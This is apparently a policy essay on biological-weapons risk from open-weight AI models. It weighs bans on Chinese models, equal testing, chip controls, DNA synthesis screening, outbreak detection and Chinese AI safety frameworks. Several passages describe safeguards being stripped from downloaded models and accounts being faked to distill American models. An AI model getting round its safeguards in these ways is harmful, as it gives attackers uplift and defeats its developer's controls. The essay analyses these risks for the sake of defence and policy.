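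Airbnb, one of the companies in the investigation, runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the models run on American infrastructure and that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Blocking payments to Alibaba would therefore not have stopped Airbnb, but a rule against using the model would, because Airbnb has lawyers to advise it and a reputation to protect.

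Trade sanctions have a similar weakness. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which American companies may not send certain goods and technology without a licence. Zhipu, the developer also known as Z.ai, is on the list. Hugging Face could still use Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in it suffered, because downloading a published file sends the developer nothing. A listing therefore doesn't seem to cut off American access to published weights, although Axios describes it as effectively cutting off access.

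This has little to do with biological weapons. Airbnb's assistant helps guests with their bookings, so replacing it wouldn't stop anyone from getting help with a weapon. A ban might hurt Chinese developers in the long run, since some of their newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, but most users pay nothing, so losing them would cost the developers little.

Replacing Chinese models with American ones, as the chairmen propose, would not help much either. They find that the United States has no open-weight models that compete with the Chinese ones on price and performance, and they want it to build some. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill with a similar aim. More capable American open-weight models would give businesses an alternative to Chinese suppliers, but they would also give attackers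 another capable model whose refusals they could remove.

### Ban Chinese models, or test every model?

The best argument for a ban based on nationality is that tests cannot find everything. The chairmen argue that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect, and that their developers increasingly answer to Beijing. A buyer who fears a hidden flaw or a future cut-off has some reason to avoid a supplier, however well its model scores. This argument is reasonable for spying and dependence, but much weaker for biological help, which testers can measure fairly directly by asking a model for it.

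MacCarthy wants the same tests for all models, foreign and domestic, open and closed, and a ban on those that fail. For biological risk, this is better than a ban on Chinese models, which would leave Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on the market even though it refused far fewer dangerous requests in Reflection's tests than the stricter American models did. A ban on Chinese models would also exclude one whose developer had carefully removed dangerous biology. Equal tests would give that developer a reason to remove it, since passing would open the American market. MacCarthy adds that this would give Washington something to offer Beijing in talks, and that Washington loses this leverage by leaving open models out of its review.

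But the results depend heavily on how the tests treat refusals. Anyone can remove refusals from an open-weight model, so a serious test would remove them first and measure how well the model answers without them. The House report puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Most of the capable open-weight models might fail such a test. All 13 in Reflection's comparison, American and Chinese, beat human experts on questions about dangerous pathogens. Equal tests could then amount to a ban on capable open-weight models in general, which MacCarthy himself calls "a terrible idea". To avoid that, regulators would have to base the limit on real uplift rather than test scores, and researchers have barely measured uplift for trained people.

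*Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, an essay by The Counterfactual on biological risk from open-weight models, sensibly proposes that most of its restrictions apply only if the government first concludes, for instance from standardised tests, that the risk is unacceptable.

The government would also have to test much faster. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, all weeks or months after release. CNAS wants one within 72 hours of each release. Even that would be too late to stop early downloads, but hosts and businesses could learn from it what to avoid. Companies would also have to trust the results. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the department's testing centre, formerly CAISI, had been asked to report informally to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence.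 If testers seem to favour American companies, foreign developers will have less reason to change their models to pass.

### Slowing new models with chip controls

Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of advanced chips. The United States has restricted exports of the best ones to China since October 2022, and the United States and its allies also restrict exports of the machines that make them. These controls can lengthen the capability lag by making each new Chinese model slower or more expensive to train, but they don't affect existing models.

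A simple model shows how much delay to expect. Suppose a frontier model took *C* units of computing to train and a Chinese developer has *K*. Better methods divide the computing needed for the same ability by *g* each year, while the developer's supply multiplies by *h*. It catches up after ln(*C*/*K*) / ln(*gh*) years. If *g* is 3, *h* is 2 and the developer starts with a tenth of the computing it needs, that takes about 15 months. Halving its supply adds about five months, and so does each further halving, so even strict controls buy a limited amount of time. (The growth rates are invented.)

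China has much less computing power for AI than the United States. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones. *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) calls access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor the United States can control. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from controls that slow them, but Epoch AI's estimate also shows a large gap.

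Yet Chinese models trail by only three to eight months, so the gap in ability is smaller than the gap in chips. One reason is that a developer needs enough chips for one good training run, not as many as its rivals have in total. A House panel found that China also obtains some restricted chips through sophisticated smuggling networks (Pearson, 2026, *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says*). Chinese developers also use distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models.

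American companies can act against distillation on their own servers without Beijing's consent. Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred majority Chinese-owned companies from its services, wherever they operate. The reselling platforms in its misuse cases suggest that some companies get around such bans. Still, each copied answer saves a Chinese developer some computing, so chip controls will probably work better if American companies also make copying harder.

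In the earlier invented example, open-weight models took six months to catch up with a new American model. If controls stretched that to nine months, the average uplift withheld over the nine months would rise from 20% to 25%. The gain is modest, but it applies to experts as well as novices, which is rare among these measures.

Chip controls could also make the problem worse, because a Chinese company without enough chips to serve its customers has more reason to publish its model's weights and let others run it. It is unclear how much this influences companies' decisions.

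A more common objection is that the controls weaken Beijing's reasons to cooperate. If Chinese officials think Washington wants to hold their industry back, they may see a proposed safety limit as another attempt to do that. The controls also encourage Chinese companies to switch to domestic chips, and once they do, Washington has less to bargain with.

This argument has some merit, but recent events don't support its strongest form. The two governments agreed to their AI dialogue in May 2026 with the controls in place, and Bessent credited the American lead for Beijing's interest, though he had an obvious motive to say so. MacCarthy thinks cooperation can continue despite disputes over chips if it stays narrow and technical, and he points out that the two countries already work together against child pornography and online scams. But agreeing to talk is much easier than accepting limits,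 and the controls may matter more when Beijing has to give something up. If Washington offered to relax them in return for safeguards, it would lose some of the delay they provide.

### A company and a person at home

These measures have very different effects on a company choosing an AI supplier and on a person who wants a weapon and has already downloaded a model.

| Lever | Company choosing a supplier | Person with a downloaded copy |
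|---|---|---|
| European duties | Prefers developers that comply | No effect unless the developer changed the training |
| American review | No effect on its choice of a Chinese open-weight model | No effect |
| Duties on sharing sites and hosts | Gets a filtered service or looks elsewhere | No effect on the copy he has |
| Purchasing bans | Switches to keep its contracts | No effect |
| Chip controls | Waits longer for a better Chinese model | Also waits longer |

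The company is easy to influence because it signs contracts, undergoes audits and can lose customers, so a modest penalty is often enough. It can also choose another supplier, because it needs only a model that answers its customers well. Its staff can stop using Chinese models even if they don't believe the models are dangerous.

A person running a model at home needs none of the things the company could lose. The model sends nothing to a server, so nobody else can see his questions unless police seize his computer. A government could make it a crime to possess a banned model, as it does with some other files. That would deter many curious people and might let police step in before an attack. But a shorter sentence for possession would do little to deter someone prepared to commit mass murder, who already risks life in prison.

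The levers work better against people who don't yet have a copy, especially novices. In the earlier hypothetical case of malicious novices and experts, experts accounted for most of the added risk. If hosting rules cut the share of refused novices who reach an unguarded model from 30% to 10%, but left the experts' share at 95%, safeguards would remove 25% of the added risk instead of 22%. If the rules also cut the experts' share to 80%, safeguards would remove 35%. Hosting rules that hinder experts even slightly therefore reduce risk much more than rules that hinder only novices.

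Some experts' use of AI may be easier to control than that of the person at home, because they work for organisations. A university can require its biologists to use filtered models on its computers, and a government that funds the university can make it do so. Such rules would do little to restrict the military research institute in Anthropic's September report if that institute's own government wanted the work done.

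## Which defences work whichever AI an attacker uses?

Some defences act on an attacker's materials or on the resulting outbreak, so they work equally well whether the attacker was advised by a Chinese model, an American one or a textbook. DNA synthesis screening is the most developed, and American rules on it will become much stricter by October 2027. But only about a tenth of the world's suppliers visibly screen their orders, and screening has done badly in at least one realistic test. Premise 5, that nothing else compensates for missing safeguards in Chinese systems, is therefore too strong, though these defences are still much weaker than they could be.

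### How DNA screening works

Biologists usually order long stretches of DNA from a supplier, which makes the molecule from the sequence they send and posts it to them. Some laboratories make DNA on the premises with a machine called a benchtop synthesiser. In both cases a design on a computer has to be turned into physical material, which gives someone a chance to check it, whatever software helped with the design.

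Suppliers that screen follow roughly the same steps. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* describes an emerging consensus on stricter checks for orders that look riskier. The supplier first confirms every customer's identity. Software then compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Most orders match nothing and go ahead.

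When an order does match, a person reviews it. The reviewer asks where the customer works, what the material is for and whether the institution has approved the project. *基因合成筛查的机制及应用* (Wang, Sun and Zhang, 2025), a Chinese review of gene synthesis screening, lists publications, business licences and research plans among the possible evidence. If doubts remain, the supplier holds the order and tells the authorities. It also keeps records, which could later help investigators trace who bought what.

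The human review is expensive because many matches are false alarms. Wang and colleagues explain that the software often flags genes that come from a dangerous organism but play no direct part in causing disease. It can also miss a dangerous sequence that isn't in the database. AI-designed sequences have made screening harder, and major suppliers have updated their methods in response.

Screening still looks cheap for the security it provides. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and notes that free software has made screening cheaper for suppliers. The £3.50 estimate is only a rough guide, because it must depend heavily on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows.

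### What the law requires

| Place | Position in late 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy issued in November 2026, fully in force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and the suppliers they use |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, with adoption expected in 2027 | All firms making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU, if it passes |
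| United Kingdom | Guidance issued in October 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
| China | No national screening rule | Nobody, though some large firms screen voluntarily |

The new American policy on DNA screening is the most important change so far. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who takes federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines for making it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, screen orders above a short minimum length with approved software, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

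Under the previous framework, suppliers mostly vouched for their own screening. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now verify the screening software, and the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers. NIST will also try to get test orders past the suppliers. But NIST's duties depend on funding that Congress may not provide, and a future president could rewrite the policy.

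Screening rules tied to federal funding don't cover private buyers. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Export controls and rules on regulated toxins still forbid certain sales regardless of who is paying, according to *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry*. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole market. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, signed an open letter supporting a legal requirement (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the signatories). The AI companies' obvious interest in a defence that others have to operate doesn't make screening a bad one.

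The European proposal is broader than the American policy because it would bind suppliers regardless of who funds the customer. It would allow fines of up to 5% of a firm's worldwide annual revenue, according to Mehta and Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026). Britain's guidance asks for similar checks but carries no penalties. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that the guidance tells suppliers to verify every customer's identity and have customers update their details every 18 months. In August, Internet Info Agency's *UK Plans Legislation to Regulate AI-Driven Gene Synthesis Amid Biosecurity Concerns* (2026) reported that the British government was considering a law.

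### Who still isn't checking

Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that an outsider can identify, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). Some others may screen without saying so, and the count gives small and large firms equal weight. Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* reported that the five companies founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen, estimated that they had about 80% of world capacity. That figure is old and self-reported, but suppliers probably screen well over a tenth of synthetic DNA.

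However, an attacker needs only one careless supplier, and even careful ones can fail. Splitting an order among several firms can hide its purpose, because each firm sees only its own part. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which an invented organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of a dangerous historical virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six shipped them, including 12 of the 13 consortium members. Membership of the consortium therefore did not guarantee that a supplier would refuse the order, which is a good reason for NIST to run such tests itself. The test does not show that a novice could have used the fragments.

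Benchtop machines are a gap because nobody outside the laboratory sees the order. The American policy requires new machines to block any job that approved software hasn't cleared, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies, but it doesn't cover machines already in use. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University complains that manufacturers are encouraged but not required to buy back old machines. She adds that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch, so screening covers only some routes to a dangerous pathogen.

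One funder of this work wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Up to a fifth of firms could then still ship without checking, so the funder also wants enough secrecy that an attacker can't easily tell which firms those are.

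The remaining gaps are less damaging than they look because changing DNA suppliers is harder than changing chatbots. People can try a second chatbot for free and without identifying themselves. A second DNA order takes money and a delivery address, and the supplier may report it to the police, so someone who would try five chatbots may well hesitate to try five suppliers.

### Does screening depend on China too?

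Mehta and Hopkins call China the largest market without national guidance on screening. Zhang's 2025 presentation on the Chinese industry, *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology*, put Chinese sales in 2023 at 0.9 billion yuan, about an eighth of the 7.16 billion yuan sold worldwide.

Chinese law regulates biological risk but does not mention screening. Wang and colleagues explain that the Biosecurity Law makes organisations that develop biotechnology responsible for identifying the risks of their work, and requires the state to trace important equipment and special biological agents. Separate regulations sort disease-causing microbes into four classes and set rules for handling each. A supplier could use screening to meet its duties under the Biosecurity Law, but nothing requires it to.

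Some large Chinese firms screen orders anyway. BGI and Tsingke Biotech belong to the industry consortium and attest that they follow its standards. Zhang's team at Tianjin University surveyed the industry and found that practice varied between firms and that suppliers relied too much on who the customer was. Firms applied high standards to foreign orders and low ones to domestic orders. Profit margins were very thin, and firms worried about the cost of a legal requirement.

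An attacker in Europe who orders from a Chinese firm would apparently face a stricter check than an attacker in China. Foreign governments can't do much about orders placed within China. But an epidemic that started in a Chinese city would hurt China first, so Beijing has more reason than anyone to tighten checks on them.

Mehta and Hopkins think American rules can get some foreign suppliers to screen DNA orders without Beijing's cooperation. American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and any supplier that wants their business has to meet American standards. They estimate that a law covering the whole American market could reach roughly half of all orders worldwide. Zhang's survey is a reason to discount that estimate, because a firm can meet those standards for its American customers and keep checking its other customers less carefully.

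Chinese specialists want screening but are wary of importing American systems. Wang and colleagues object that platforms built on American guidance also apply American export controls to foreign customers, and that it is unclear whether Chinese rules would let order data leave the country. They want China to build its own system and help write the international standard. The nonprofit IBBIS has tried to avoid such suspicion by basing its free screening software in Switzerland. Two separate systems that catch the same orders would protect people about as well as a shared one, so parallel action could achieve much without a treaty.

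### Dangerous data and design tools

Some specialised biological models can design new sequences, and safeguards on a chatbot don't affect someone who runs such a model directly. One response is to restrict access to the data that models are trained on. If a laboratory releases its most dangerous results only to approved researchers, OpenAI and Moonshot can't train a model on them, and neither can someone adapting a downloaded model at home.

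Restricting access works only for data that nobody has published yet. It could start quickly and needs little money, but it would hinder science, since vaccine researchers would have to apply for the kind of data they can now download. One laboratory anywhere could also undo the restriction for everyone by posting equivalent data.

Governments have so far done more to control research than data. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), an American policy of July 2026 on high-risk life sciences calls for monitoring the dangers from AI and treats some experiments as too dangerous to pursue at all. If those experiments are not done, there is no data from them to leak.

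China already controls biological data strictly when it sees a national interest. Xinhua's *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026) reports that joint research with foreigners on Chinese people's genetic material needs official approval, as does sending the material abroad. These rules protect privacy and national security, but they cover human genes, not pathogens. A draft policy from October is more relevant to pathogens because it would ban or restrict exports of key biomedical technologies, including platforms for "gain-of-function" work, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities (Liu, 2026, *China looks to ban foreign acquisitions of critical biopharma platforms*). The motive seems to be mainly commercial, but a ban would also slow the spread of the technology.

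Developers can also watermark what their design tools produce. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. A DNA supplier that found the watermark would know where the design came from. But it could conclude nothing from an order without one, because an attacker can use a tool whose developer doesn't add watermarks. Watermarks will therefore be more useful for clearing honest customers quickly than for catching dishonest ones.

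### Finding an outbreak early

Methods for detecting a spreading pathogen work whichever AI model helped to make it. Doctors tend to notice a new disease only when enough people with unusual symptoms have come to hospital. Regularly testing wastewater or arriving travellers for unfamiliar genetic material can find it sooner.

Those extra days matter because infections can grow exponentially. If infections double every *t* days, finding the outbreak *n* days earlier divides the number of people infected when it is found by 2^(*n*/*t*). With an illustrative doubling time of five days, finding it 15 days earlier means an eighth as many infections.

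Present monitoring systems are patchy. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the Covid-19 pandemic as a stress test that existing monitoring failed. Britain set out a new approach to biological surveillance in July, in the Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026). A monitoring network can give an answer within days once it exists, but it takes years to build. It is also easy to cut, because its staff and laboratories need funding even in years when they find nothing.

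China's cooperation would help detect outbreaks early, as its silence over SARS showed. But a country can test wastewater from its own airports without anyone's permission. This might alert it to an outbreak in China much earlier than it would otherwise learn of one, though later than if Chinese doctors had reported it.

Monitoring may also deter some attackers. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues count the ability to work out who was responsible for an attack as a deterrent in itself. It should deter governments most, because they have something to lose, and will do much less to deter someone who expects to die in the attack.

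### Vaccines, treatments and masks

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence of how fast medicine can respond. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccine that December, about 11 months later. No earlier vaccine against a new disease had come nearly as quickly. The American vaccine programme alone cost more than $10 billion. Governments have since adopted a goal of 100 days, which would require doing much of the research and factory preparation before anyone knows what the disease is.

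Treatments can be quicker if an existing drug happens to work, but nobody can count on that. Good respirators, by contrast, filter the air whatever is in it, so governments can buy them years ahead. At roughly $30 each, reusable respirators for ten million essential workers would cost about $300 million. Governments need to stockpile them before an attack, since in 2020 hospitals in many countries ran short of masks within weeks.

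Britain is funding work on several of these problems together. In October it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect threats and develop vaccines. The public investment is $134 million (Moon, 2026, *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*), and companies' pledges bring the total to up to £300 million (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*). The lab is only weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether it will succeed.

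All these measures limit the harm from an attack instead of preventing it. They do little against a toxin that makes people ill immediately and doesn't spread. But they could save most of the lives at stake in an epidemic, which is the case that worries people most.

### What another layer adds

In the worst case of substitution considered earlier, refusals withhold only 9% of the uplift. A layer of defence outside the model that stopped half of AI-assisted attempts would halve the remaining risk from them, whether the help came from GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 or both. A second layer that stopped half of the rest would leave a quarter of that risk.

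A layer of this kind also stops attacks made without AI, which refusals can't do. Suppose, as before, that AI multiplies the yearly risk of an attack by *m*, and that a new layer stops a share *d* of all attempts. The risk is then (1 − *d*)*m* times what it was before AI. The layer offsets the whole increase from AI if *d* is at least 1 − 1/*m*.

| If AI multiplies the risk by | a new layer cancels the increase by stopping |
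|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% of attempts |
| 1.4 | 29% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 80% |

Existing screening has already lowered the starting risk, so only improvements can offset the risk that AI adds. In the table, fairly ordinary improvements would make up for AI adding 10% or even 40% to the risk, without any change to Chinese models, but they probably would not be enough if AI multiplied the risk fivefold.

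The halving assumes that the layers are independent, meaning that an attempt that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. That assumption is doubtful. If two independent layers would each stop half of all attempts on their own, a quarter get through both. But if 80% of the attempts that get past the first layer also get past the second, 40% get through. If every attempt that gets past the first also gets past the second, half get through, and the second layer adds nothing.

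The gaps in these defences probably overlap to some extent. The virologists in Anthropic's misuse cases had jobs at real institutions, which is what customer checks are meant to verify. A state laboratory may have its own machines. Zakaria and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, and warn that attackers who can choose among countries can in effect line up the holes. AI may also help people look legitimate on paper, so the same model could weaken two layers at once.

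In the earlier invented case, with AI's help, 100 malicious novices together had about a 0.5% chance of success and five experts about 7%. Screening that stops 90% of the novices' attempts but only 30% of the experts' would cut the total from 7.5% to about 5%, a reduction of a third, even though it would stop nearly nine in ten attempts if everyone tried once. The remaining risk would be slightly below the 5.1% that these people posed without AI or the extra screening.

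Detection and vaccines depend less on who the attacker is. Wastewater testing can find the same virus whether a professor or a student released it. A skilled attacker can take known vaccines into account, but he can't easily hide the fact that people in a city are ill. These later defences are the most likely to work against experts, which is a reason to spend more on them than their cost and slowness would suggest.

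### Is defence too slow?

The obvious objection to relying on these defences is that they spread much more slowly than AI models. People all over the world can have copies of a model's weights within a day of a company publishing them. The American screening policy began with an executive order in May 2025 and will be fully in force 29 months later. Chinese models have been taking three to eight months to catch up with American ones, so several generations of them will have appeared by then. Defenders also have to protect everybody, since an attacker may need to succeed only once.

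Much of this is right, but an attacker can't use information as fast as he can download it, because he still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work. Defenders can also begin before the model exists, which is the idea behind Toner's adaptation buffer. Screening software, masks and wastewater stations don't depend on which model the attacker uses.

Defenders also have AI, and they usually have more money and better laboratories than attackers. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's ability to expand the range of solutions deserves at least as much attention as its threat. That seems fair for vaccine design, where a faster search for candidates saves time. AI helps less with trials and manufacturing, which took up most of 2020 for the Covid-19 vaccines.

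The objection that these defences cost too much is weaker than the objection that they are too slow, because most of them would be worth having even without AI. In the earlier illustration, human-caused outbreaks killed an expected 5,000 people a year without AI. Halving that would save an expected 2,500 lives a year, and better detection and vaccines would also save people from natural epidemics, which are certain to come. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness for this reason.

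Governments know most of this and still move slowly. The policy came 15 months after the president's deadline, and Drew Endy of Stanford University told Science that NIST has a lot to do in a short time, with no certainty of funding. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills on private buyers and pass the combined bill early in the next session, with binding rules a year later. Those rules would then arrive in 2028 at the earliest.

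## What does China already do to limit the risk?

China regulates AI more than the substitution argument implies, but its binding rules mostly concern political content and public services. Nearly everything that deals with both AI and biological weapons is voluntary. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that allows it to withhold the weights of its most dangerous models. Premise 3, that Chinese systems will give the help American ones refuse, remains largely true of the models already in circulation but is less certain for future ones.

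### Binding rules and advice

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures on generative AI services, which the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued in 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company whose service could influence public opinion must register its model and pass a security assessment before launch. It must show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects people's rights and is adequately reliable. A 2025 national standard sets out the tests in more detail. It covers 31 kinds of risk under five headings, none of which is about weapons: content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability.

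The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in China. They cover a chatbot hosted for those users, but not model weights that someone in another country downloads and runs.

| Measure | Legal force | Treatment of biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding on public AI services in China | Nothing specific |
| Standard for generative AI services (2025) | Recommended | No separate heading |
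| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, 2025, 2026) | Guidance | Describes the danger and suggests precautions |
| Biosecurity Law (2021) | Binding | Bans the weapons and regulates laboratories, but sets no specific duties for AI developers |
| Tianjin guidelines (2021) | Voluntary | Advise scientists on preventing misuse |

Of China's measures, the AI Safety Governance Framework comes closest to addressing AI help with biological weapons. TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, has published a new version every September since 2024. In the first version, it advised developers to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training data. The government drafted version 2.0 with research organisations and leading companies, according to Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*. In that version, TC260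 warned that terrorists could use AI to learn how to make such weapons, which would make existing controls ineffective, and acknowledged that people could misuse open models. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (TC260, 2026) adds a long appendix on AI agents and a warning that models may start to improve themselves faster than people can foresee.

The advice on training data may be the most useful part, because its effect remains after someone downloads the model. But Chinese models score high on questions about dangerous pathogens, which suggests that developers have filtered their training data narrowly, if at all.

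Guidance from a body under the regulator probably carries more weight than the word "guidance" suggests. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 陈 (2026) quotes the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, who calls version 3.0 a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies even though it isn't compulsory. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a "toolbox" that prepared the way for more detailed rules. Two years later, those rules still don't include a test for biological misuse.

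The Biosecurity Law bans the development and possession of biological weapons, whatever tools someone uses to design them. It gives the police grounds to arrest an attacker in China, but gives an AI company no particular reason to change a model. The Tianjin guidelines are a code of conduct that Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and an international network of science academies agreed on in 2021. Under the guidelines, scientists and their institutions should consider how others might misuse their research, and train staff about this risk. Trained biologists account for much of the risk of biological weapons, so a code for them is sensible, but it will influence careless scientists more than malicious ones.

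### Why political filters don't stop biological misuse

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese AI rules primarily target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. A model can avoid forbidden political subjects and still answer questions about dangerous viruses. DeepSeek has to follow the Interim Measures because it offers its models to the Chinese public, but DeepSeek-V3.1 answered nearly all the dangerous requests in SecureBio's test.

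The political rules show what the state could require. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese companies train some political restrictions into the weights, so they remain after a download. Companies could train in biological refusals the same way, though users could remove those too. The regulator already has a registration system and a test that models must pass before launch. Adding biological questions to that test would be much easier than creating a licensing system from scratch, as Washington would have to.

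Existing controls probably protect China better than they protect other countries. Internet users in China face several layers of identity checks and surveillance, so someone there who asks a hosted model for help with a weapon is relatively easy to trace. These measures don't apply to someone in Europe who runs a downloaded copy of the same model.

### Tests that companies volunteer for

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, tests Chinese models for safety and security. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes the process: companies register, CAICT assesses their models in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises the results. CAICT works with an industry alliance to persuade companies to join.

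In July 2025 CAICT published ratings of how safely 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu write computer code. It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete code for an attack. CAICT also found that harmful answers from a Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke them.

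CAICT is evidently willing to report bad results, but it usually doesn't name the models, so customers can't tell which are riskiest and developers face little embarrassment. None of the five categories in the 2026 tests is devoted to biology, so a certificate is little evidence of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

ChinAI also cites an interview with Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who helped shape Chinese AI policy. The interview describes a system that relies mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems to the government in time, and doesn't require companies to regularly attack their own frontier models to find weaknesses.

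### The Shanghai framework and its open-weight companion

The most detailed Chinese guidance on catastrophic misuse comes from outside the ministries. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It defines "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risks and can lead a developer to halt development or release. One red line is making harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread. The laboratory used the framework in its 2025 tests of Chinese and American models.

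Version 2.0 divides risk management into six stages, from identifying risks to governing them within the company. It sets separate red lines for biological weapons, chemical safety, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. For models in the yellow zone, it relies on three safeguards that require the model to be hosted: checking who users are, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring how people deploy the model.

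Concordia AI and Z.ai tried to fill this gap in November 2026 with a companion framework for open weights, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Under the framework, developers should weigh four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. Publishing weights increases the risk from the first two, because the developer can't restrict who uses the model or where. An ability that is acceptable in a hosted model may therefore be too dangerous in an open-weight one. How well society can withstand the harm depends partly on outside defences such as DNA synthesis screening, so a country that screens well can tolerate more capable models.

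Tse and colleagues also describe how a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for unskilled users to download. Developers should therefore test what someone could get from a maliciously retrained copy as well as from the model as released. For models in the yellow zone, the framework recommends alternatives to immediate publication, such as giving approved researchers access first or offering the model only as a hosted service while the developer evaluates the weights.

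Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing dual-use risks. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then opened hosted access more widely, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's policy is more specific about when a company should withhold a model's weights. The company published a 12-page summary in the transparency centre on its website. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), DeepSeek asks in each area what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available precautions reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

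DeepSeek assesses hosted services and open weights separately, so a model approved for its website still needs separate approval before its weights can be offered for download. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that every model the company intends to publish must be tested in all four areas without its server filters.

DeepSeek then compares the model with rival models and puts it in one of three tiers. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek does this separately for each area, so a model that is mediocre overall can still be in the top tier for biology.

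| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | The normal safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | An analysis against red lines, precautions that preferably still work after release, and approval from the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the best frontier models | The committee's approval, and an analysis showing a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

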